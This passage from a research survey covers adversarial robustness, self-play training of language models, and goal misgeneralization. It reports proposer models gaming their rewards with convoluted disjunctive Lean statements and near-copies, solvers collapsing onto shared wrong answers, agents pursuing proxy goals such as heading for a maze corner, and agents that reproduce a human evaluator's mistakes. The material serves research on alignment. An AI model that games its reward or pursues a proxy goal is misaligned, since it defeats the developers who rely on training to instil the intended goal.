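A defender can also wait until an input arrives and use compute on that input alone. Marro and Lombardi's proposal, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on every incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker has changed x into x′ and the label has changed. Because distance is symmetric, the defender's attack on x′ can find x, or a similar input, and flag x′. If the defender's search is exact, the check flags every attack within the chosen distance. Evading the check from further away is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running it is only as hard as an ordinary attack, so the complexity gap now favors the defender.

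Counter-Attack also flags harmless inputs that lie near a decision boundary. The leading CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.7% of images correctly and withstands known attacks on 73.7%, so an exact check would flag at least 20% of ordinary test images. Exact checks are far too slow for a network of that size. A faster, inexact search would miss some attacks, and the guarantee would again depend on whether the defender searches harder than the attacker.

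Language models can spend extra compute by reasoning for longer. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps mainly when a model is already somewhat robust. They cite an OpenAI study in which longer reasoning greatly reduced the success of many text attacks, but the highest setting only reduced how often altered images fooled a reasoning model from 46% to 39%.

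The researchers' own experiments used three models that accept images and had received different amounts of adversarial training. As a crude way to add compute, they put an instruction to resist the attack into the prompt and repeated part of it up to five times. They then measured the average number of search steps an attacker needed across 12 cases.

| Adversarial training | No instruction | Once | Five times |
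|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model clearly gained the most, but two thirds of its gain came from including the instruction once, and the further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is not much larger than the uncertainty in either number. Sixty-three steps is also a small budget for an attacker with access to the model. With a tighter limit on changes to the image, the lightly trained model also improved, from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. McDonald and colleagues also cite evidence that longer reasoning can increase the risk if the attacker can see it.

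Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that compute spent after the input arrives can achieve something no fixed model can. They start with classification, and ask when a single attack can fool every defender below a certain size. Their attacker may send any input, provided the defender can't tell it from an ordinary one. For every classification task that is learnable within their size limits, they show that at least one of these exists, ignoring constant factors:

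- an attack of size S that works against all defenders much smaller than √S, or
- a defense of size S that works against all attackers much smaller than √S.

If S is a trillion operations, the weaker side would have fewer than a million. The proof sets up a zero-sum game between small attackers and defenders, then uses Lipton and Young's result that a mixture of a few strategies is nearly optimal. Whichever side wins this game can combine its few strategies into one larger program. A developer can't use the theorem to determine whether the attack or the defense exists for a given task, and the guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of its inputs, while the defense may allow errors on up to 54% unless its warnings distinguish attacks from ordinary inputs by a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

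The proof requires each question to have one right answer, so that when two defenders disagree, at least one is wrong. When many answers are valid, as in writing text, the either-or result can fail if the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which each question is a stage of a long calculation and a valid answer must advance it by a certain number of steps. A fixed model can hold only as much of the calculation as its training had time to compute. An attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, and encryption keeps the model from seeing how far along each question is. A defender that can compute after seeing the question carries out the missing steps. In this task, a defender that trains with budget S and uses roughly √S per batch of questions withstands attackers with budgets of order S, while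 fixed models trained with the same budget fail against attackers with much smaller budgets.

The result depends on several cryptographic assumptions and a task designed to produce it. The defender's extra computation never uses the trained model, so the proof doesn't show that a language model becomes safer by reasoning for longer.

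## Language models that write their own training problems

Adversarial training usually starts from images or questions that people have already collected. A language model can also write new problems and train on them, if something can check its answers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) write that in principle "nothing bounds" the learning of such methods, but they report that existing versions stop improving in long runs.

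### A proposer, a checker and a solver

In *asymmetric self-play*, a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. Bailey and colleagues trace the idea to 2017 work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues on navigation and control. One agent, Alice, acted for a while, and then a second agent, Bob, had to repeat or undo what Alice had done. Alice earned reward when Bob took longer than Alice had. The tasks were rarely impossible because Alice had already carried them out.

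A language model can write a problem without being able to solve it, so these systems need a separate checker. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model both proposes and solves the problems. It writes short Python programs, which the Python interpreter runs, and then has to work out a program's output, its input or the program itself. R-Zero, also from 2025, starts with two copies of one model and trains one to propose problems and the other to solve them. The proposer earns reward for problems near the limit of the solver's ability. Neither system starts from a collection of human-written problems.

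*CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on how to reward proposers, gives Absolute Zero's reward as 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer earns it only if s is above 0 and below 1. With 8 attempts, the rewards are:

| Correct attempts | Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
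| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A single success earns the highest reward, but very hard tasks often produce no successes and so no reward. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest at p ≈ 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak moves down to about 0.06. This reward therefore favors harder tasks than learnability does, and the gap grows with the number of attempts.

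The formula also gives the same reward to two tasks with the same solve rate, even if one teaches a useful method and the other is merely confusing.

### A guide for Lean problems

Bailey and colleagues studied what happens when a proposer trains on this kind of reward for a long time. They used a fixed list of 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. The proposer and solver both started as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that already had extensive training in Lean. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the Guide, which is a lightly adapted copy of the same model. Each round has four steps:

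1. For each statement on the list that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related statement that should be easier.
2. The solver makes 8 attempts at every statement, old and new, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs of statements that it proved in at most half its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward equal to a difficulty score times the Guide's score.

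The difficulty score is 1 − s, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The Guide rates from 0 to 5 how useful the new statement is for proving the original. It adds as many as two points for a simple conclusion and one if the statement has no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion sets the whole score to zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new statement in 2 of 8 attempts, which gives a difficulty score of 0.75. The Guide gives 4 points for relevance, 1 for a fairly simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. A statement proved only once has a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but gets no reward if its conclusion is convoluted.

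After 6.3 million attempts, or about 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the list than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model's score was its *pass@4*, the share of statements it proved at least once in four attempts. The 7B model had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and had trained on its successes.

Plain reinforcement learning on the same list, with the same starting model, is a fairer comparison. Curves fitted to both runs project a 7% higher ceiling for self-play. Self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that the best plain run had left unproved after 4 million attempts, though it made twice as many attempts.

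Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write convoluted problems. Over 80% of its statements had a disjunction ("A or B or C") as their conclusion, compared with under 10% in the original list. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving one part of a disjunction proves the whole, so the extra parts can complicate a statement without adding useful mathematics. The solver proved more of these statements than of those written with the Guide, but they helped it less with the original list.

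However, the Guide had only a small effect on the final result. The projected ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the estimate varies by about 1.1% when the researchers refit it to random halves of the data. Tying each new statement to an unproved one may matter more. When the researchers removed both this link and the Guide, self-play did no better than plain reinforcement learning. A proposer that kept the link but never trained did better, until the solver had mastered most of the proposer's statements.

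The solver can also cut off the proposer's reward. With a different training algorithm, the solver's attempts became much less varied, and it tended to prove a statement either every time or never. The proposer is rewarded for neither outcome, so it stopped learning.

The researchers also read the proposer's output during a long trial run, noted its flaws and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to problems with those flaws. The Guide might still fail to penalize new kinds of useless problems.

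### Filtering the tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of which tasks enter training matters more than the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write Python programs and predict the programs' output. Their filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times.

The researchers tested seven combinations of filter and rewards. A "truthful" proposer earns reward according to how often the solver fails to give the program's real output. The alternative compares the solver's answers with the output the proposer claims. The solver earns reward either for a correct answer or for agreement, which is the share of its 16 answers that match. They repeated the experiment in a tiny language of 15 operators, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

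| Filter | Proposer | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truthful | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Truthful | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claims | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truthful | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claims | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Truthful | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claims | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

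Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language. In Python, accuracy rose greatly in every run with the filter and fell almost to zero in every run without it.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. First, some Python programs print something different each time, for example because they depend on a random ordering. When these filled the training pool, even a reward for correct answers became uninformative. The tiny language has no such programs, and without a filter, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed close to their starting accuracy. Second, solvers rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages, because sixteen identical wrong answers earn the full reward.

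In Python, a truthful proposer made this second kind of collapse happen sooner. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's answers converge most easily. The solver gets no extra reward for converging on the right answer, so clean tasks only speed up the move to a shared wrong one. The final results are less clear, since both Python runs ended near zero and, in the tiny language, the run with the truthful proposer finished with the higher accuracy.

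Test accuracy was a poor early indicator of collapse. The researchers let a fixed share of the programs that failed the filter into training, using the proposer's own claims and the agreement reward. At 5%, the gap between agreement and correctness on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that solvers, generators and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by independent measures stalls or declines.

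Filtering for validity does not ensure that the tasks are useful, though. The convoluted Lean statements were valid, and Lean checked every proof, so this kind of filter would have accepted them.

Another way to discourage useless tasks is to reward problems for their structure. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write planning and scheduling problems, and used standard optimization software to find the correct answers. They gave the model a higher reward for problems whose constraints were non-trivial and shared variables, which makes the problems hard to solve piece by piece. This reward worked better than one based on solve rates.

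### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

*CompassPlay* tries to measure a task's training value. The *gradient* of the solver's loss on a task shows how a small change to each of its weights would affect that loss. Let g be the gradient on a new task and g_ref the gradient on some reference problems that represent the skills the developer wants. A small training step of size η on the new task lowers the reference loss by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

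reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

The cosine similarity is 1 if both gradients would change the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents the proposer from getting a higher reward just by finding tasks with large gradients.

In the coding experiments, this reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests, compared with Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics gain is uncertain because results varied by almost 3 points between runs. The 32 reference problems were all mathematics problems, so the reward steered the model toward mathematics even though it trained on coding tasks. Computing the gradients also takes extra time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the gains were 1.0 points on coding tests and 0.7 on mathematics tests.

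With the new reward, the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many of the 3,323 Lean statements as it did with a solve-rate reward. After 150 rounds, though, it had proved only slightly more with the new reward, 2,031 compared with 2,010. Each figure comes from one run.

The first Lean version also failed. The reference was the solver's proof of a statement that the proposer could see, so the easiest way to match the proof's gradient was to copy the statement. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept near-copies below 0.5% from round 60 onward.

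*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a related reward without any reference problems. It trains two networks from random weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and a learner tries to predict each byte the programs output. The generator is rewarded for programs whose gradients line up with the changes in the learner's weights over the second half of training so far. Such programs build on what the learner has been able to learn. The researchers had first considered rewarding unpredictable output, but a program can produce that by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

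The generator soon found programs with recognizable mathematical patterns. One that printed the Fibonacci sequence appeared by round 512, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained none. As training continued, the learner got better at predicting text, images, music and speech without training on any of them. Learners trained on random programs improved much more slowly. The researchers did use samples of text and DNA to choose training settings, and their models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Training on hand-designed artificial grammars gave better results on text and computer code.

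### Environments for agents

An agent that uses tools or plays games needs a whole environment that responds to its actions. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to write such environments as Python programs and to act in them. The model also writes a hint for each environment. The agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference in average return is the estimate of regret. If the agent averages 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, the estimate is 0.35. The agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist.

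Unlike a second agent, a hint can make the estimated regret high when the agent has no skill to learn, such as when an environment hides a random code and the hint narrows it down. The T-shaped mazes have the same problem, because the agent can only guess which way to turn. The prompt for writing hints forbids giving away the exact answer, which helps somewhat. Estimated regret also makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% is for keeping the agent's win rate between 40% and 60%, and shrinks outside that range.

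SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for training on the best fixed set of environments. SPADE's largest gains, up to 18 points, were on program-generated puzzles, while scores on competition mathematics rose by only about 1 point.

The system depends on documents from outside the model. The designer reads one from a large collection of web pages and textbooks before writing an environment. Without these documents, the average score was 53.5, and at one stage the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Without a memory of past environments, the average was 53.2. Without both the memory and the designer's training, the score fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model's score.

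In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the tasks are designed by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the learner, so the method is not self-play. Claude makes existing command-line tasks harder over 15 generations by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. Each new task must have a working reference solution, and an agent that does nothing must fail. In the later generations, three frontier models failed every attempt, but the reference solutions show that the tasks could be solved. The learner moves on to a harder task only after it succeeds in more than 6 of 8 attempts.

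This training raised the scores of two Qwen models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points. Their best checkpoints reached 71.5% and 64.9%. In a comparison method, Claude Opus 5 also wrote the tasks, but they targeted the learner's own failures and were updated every 50 training steps. The models reached 62.9% and 55.1% with that method. Adapting the order of the tasks to the learner was apparently enough here, and designing them around its weaknesses gave no advantage.

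### Whether anything bounds the learning

The supply of problems is unlimited. A model can always write another program, and if P ≠ NP, every efficient SAT solver gets some formulas wrong. But a proposer that earns reward only when the solver sometimes succeeds has to write problems close to what the solver can already do. Learning can stop when the proposer no longer finds anything new in that range.

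This seems to have happened in the filtered Python runs. In the run that used real outputs for both rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. In the run that used the proposer's own claims and the agreement reward, fewer than 1% of the proposals were entering training by the end. Admitting some invalid programs did not extend the learning, even when it began only after 150 steps.

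The projected ceiling of 67% in the Lean experiments is weaker evidence of a limit, because it applies to one method, one 7B model and one list of problems. Software had translated most of those problems into Lean from ordinary mathematical language, which can produce false statements. The researchers removed the statements that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, but if it missed any, no solver could reach 100%.

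Pretraining on self-written programs has a more basic limit. Cowsik and colleagues fit the learner's prediction error with the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the amount of compute and E is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the distance to the floor by the same factor. They expect a higher floor than for training on natural data, because facts about a particular world have to come from that world. A program can teach a model to recognize repetition or nested structure, but not who won an election.

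The claim that "nothing bounds their learning" therefore fits the supply of problems much better than it fits the measured results. The systems that kept improving longest had help from outside the loop, such as a list of unsolved theorems, a library of documents or a stronger model. Their progress has been shown only on fixed lists and benchmarks, which test robustness less well than newly trained adversaries like those that beat KataGo.

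Larger models may be able to keep improving for longer. SPADE's average gain was 5.2 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 5.7 for one with 8 billion and 8.1 for one with 30 billion. The full system performed best late in its 400 training steps, while versions without the documents or the memory peaked at around step 111. Even so, the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the full system's environments late in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't write environments more complex than its underlying model can express.

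## Whether adversarial training distributions teach the intended goal

Most of the failures so far have been failures of skill, such as a simulated robot falling over or KataGo losing a ring of stones it could have saved. An agent can also stay skillful in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. This can happen when another goal, the *proxy*, leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended goal during training but different behavior later.

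*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, demonstrated the problem in several games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, repeated one of the experiments with CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to dodge enemies and collect a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the middle, the agent still ran capably to the end and typically ignored the coin.

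### Two theorems about a mouse

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask whether a better choice of training levels can prevent goal misgeneralization. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze, and the reward shrinks slightly with every step. The cheese is in the top left corner of almost every training maze, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese".

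A level *separates* the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than a fixed amount C of the intended return there. On a non-separating level, every such policy loses at most C, which limits how much training there can penalize the proxy.

Their first theorem is about training that maximizes average return, as domain randomization does. It has four premises:

1. Returns lie between 0 and 1.
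2. A share α of the training levels separate the goals, and the rest are non-separating.
3. Training finds some policy within ε of the best average return, but nothing determines which one.
4. α is no larger than ε.

Training may then find a policy that is optimal for the proxy on the deployment levels. If a share β of these levels separate the goals, the policy's average return across the deployment levels falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

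Suppose ε = 0.01 and 100 of 10,000 training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner gets the best possible return in 9,900 mazes and a return at most 1 below the best in each of the others. Its average is at most 0.01 below the best, which counts as a success. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment and C is 0.9, the same mouse falls short by more than 0.9 on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and training might also find a mouse that goes to the cheese.

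The second theorem is about minimax regret, and its premises are different:

1. The agent can see the whole level.
2. Its largest expected regret, over all levels the adversary could choose, is within ε of the smallest possible.
3. The deployment levels all belong to that same set of levels.
4. The reward reflects the intended goal on every level.

The agent's average return is then within ε of the best possible under any distribution of deployment levels. Because the agent sees the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. The agent's regret is therefore at most ε on each level, so its average regret is also at most ε under any distribution of levels.

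A regret bound of ε = 0.01 rules out the mouse that always heads for the corner, because its regret is above 0.9 in some maze. This holds even if such mazes are one in a billion. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the true maximum, the bound becomes ε + η, so an adversary that is off by 0.05 raises the bound to 0.06.

The guarantee only limits lost return, so an agent can pursue any proxy goal that lowers its return by no more than ε. In the experiments, each step multiplies the reward by 0.999, so a ten-step detour lowers the return by just under 0.01. A mouse that visits the corner whenever this adds at most ten steps to its route would satisfy the guarantee.

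### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three kinds of 13-by-13 maze. *Cheese in the Corner* is the example above. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the proxy easier to learn.

*Keys and Chests* adapts an environment from Langosco and colleagues. The agent, a mouse, earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good plan. The separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

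The share of separating levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Under domain randomization, agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in separating ones, so they had evidently learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

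The regret-based methods were robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. The researchers tested each with two regret estimates. The practical one subtracts the agent's recent average return from its highest return so far on the level. The other uses the true best return instead, which the researchers could compute because the mazes are small, though in Keys and Chests this meant comparing 21,600 possible collection orders on each level.

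In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when separating levels had a 1% share, while domain randomization failed. ACCEL with exact best returns did well in all three environments at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust regret-based method overall. The adversaries usually picked separating levels far more often than random sampling did, as the theory predicts.

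Regret-based runs took about twice as long because the agent also plays some levels only to score them. But extra training time doesn't explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps, instead of the usual 200 million, gradually learned the intended goal at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, they still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps.

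The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. With only three chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so its best past return was a poor estimate of what it could have achieved. The practical estimate therefore undervalued levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and ACCEL's edits produced more of the wrong levels. Mead and colleagues' newer regret estimate might do better, but they measured how many levels agents solved and did not look for proxy goals.

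When the researchers moved the cheese around one fixed maze, some agents trained with the successful methods found it in most places but still missed it in a few.

An adversary that looks for low returns instead of high regret doesn't help agents learn the intended goal. In the Cheese in the Corner environment, about 80% of the levels it stored had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels, and the agents did badly everywhere.

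### Levels the adversary can't reach

When the original training distribution had no levels that separated the goals, PLR and the main version of ACCEL both failed. PLR can only replay levels the generator produces, and ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse but never the cheese. In another version of ACCEL, edits could put the cheese anywhere, and agents learned the intended goal even without separating levels in the original distribution.

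This worked because the cheese's position was an editable parameter. The designer doesn't have to know that the mouse will learn to prefer the corner, but must let the adversary vary whatever would expose that preference. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that prefers the corner has zero regret on every available level.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the same behavior is optimal for two goals under every available training distribution, a training method that accepts any agent that behaves optimally in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside those distributions.

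A little variety in training is sometimes enough in practice. In Shah and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level produced an agent that could find it anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly kept the cheese within a small square near the corner during training. Regret-based training sometimes taught the mouse to find cheese throughout the maze, while domain randomization did badly for every size of square. Neither theorem explains this success, which depends on how the network generalizes.

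When training is consistent with several goals, the goal a network learns is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a colored shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then let them choose between pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color. Agents trained first on one target and then on another kept some preference for features of the first. If the two targets shared a feature, agents preferred that feature more strongly, and the second target's new feature less strongly, than they otherwise would have.

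This could be a problem for an adversarial curriculum that finds levels that separate the cheese from the corner only after the mouse has learned to prefer corners. But the second stage in these comparisons contained only the new target, so nothing penalized the old preference. A maze with cheese away from the corner does penalize that preference, so it might fade faster there.

### Rewards that are wrong where it matters

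The second theorem also assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, which a developer is least likely to have checked. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the dish on levels where the dish and the cheese are apart. A regret-maximizing adversary would find those levels and train the mouse to go to the dish, and an adversary that was better at finding them would teach the mistake more thoroughly.

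For some proxies, no choice of levels can fix this. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. The agent could learn the intended goal of saying whether the code is correct, or the proxy of saying what the engineer would conclude. These goals differ only on code that the engineer misjudges, so the engineer's feedback rewards the proxy in every level that separates them.

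They prove that if such an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible under that feedback reproduces the evaluator's answers, including the mistakes. They also prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would err elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. This second result assumes that training does not favor any agent over others that behave equally well. A method that inspects an agent's internal workings might avoid this result, but harder questions would not.

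A developer with a more reliable judge can change the reward instead of the levels. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions and mathematics problems whose prompts contained cues that correlated with particular tools but were irrelevant to whether the agent needed them. When a cue later appeared and the tool wasn't needed, the rate of unnecessary calls rose by up to 39%. Adding a reward based on another model's assessment of whether each call was necessary suppressed this habit and preserved task performance. This remedy still depends on the judge being right about unusual cases.

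### When the agent can't see the whole level

If part of a level is hidden, even the best policy may have unavoidable regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the possible loss then rises from ε to ε + g, where g is the smallest achievable maximum regret over all levels minus the smallest achievable regret on the deployment distribution.

Suppose the adversary can also choose the T-shaped mazes described earlier, which force a maximum regret of at least 1, while the deployment levels all have visible cheese. Then g is 1, and an agent that always runs to the corner in the cheese mazes can still satisfy minimax regret. The researchers suggest a refinement like Beukman and colleagues'.

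### Learning that ice is common

An adversarial curriculum can also teach the agent false beliefs about how common certain conditions are. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car and ice that is hard to see. A curriculum that often picks icy roads gives the car practice in handling them, but may also teach it to drive very slowly in good weather.

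This is a problem only for features that the agent can't observe or work out. A mouse that sees the cheese can go straight to it, however rarely the cheese is there, but a driver who can't see the ice has to rely on how often roads are icy.

In the simplest test, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3, while the banana earns 10 when it is correct. Always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3. If a curriculum made the apple correct in 90% of training levels, the averages would be 2.7 and 1, and the agent would learn to choose the apple, which is the worse choice at the true rate of 70%.

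Even perfect minimax regret training gets this slightly wrong. It would have the agent choose the apple with probability 3/13, which gives the same regret whichever fruit is correct but earns only about 2.8. In practice, robust PLR did much worse. It kept switching which fruit was usually correct, and the agent ended up scoring below domain randomization, which levelled off at about 1. The best results came from letting the curriculum choose the rooms but always drawing the correct fruit at its real frequency.

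That simple fix gives up control of the hidden feature, so a driver would seldom practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose SAMPLR, which changes what the agent learns from each step:

1. The curriculum picks a level, and the agent chooses an action from what it observes.
2. The program calculates how likely each hidden condition is, given the agent's observations so far and the real frequencies.
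3. It draws a hidden condition from those probabilities and simulates the agent's action under it.
4. The agent learns from the simulated result.

The curriculum can put the agent in unusual situations while the outcomes it learns from still follow realistic odds. The researchers tested this in a racing game with invisible ice, on which the car cannot brake or accelerate. Under the real distribution, ice covered an average of about 6% of the track in training. The table gives mean returns on Formula One tracks over ten runs.

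| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | PLR with ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did better on very icy tracks and no worse under ordinary conditions. Robust PLR skewed the training data in the opposite direction from the cautious car example. Returns are higher on dry tracks, so regret can be higher there too, and Robust PLR's agents saw too little ice.

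SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, and the racing experiment used a second simulator to calculate the hidden conditions perfectly. SAMPLR also needs the real frequencies of whatever is hidden. For invisible ice, someone has to know or estimate how often roads freeze. By contrast, the guarantee against proxy goals holds for any mixture of deployment levels, so a developer can use it without knowing how common each level will be.
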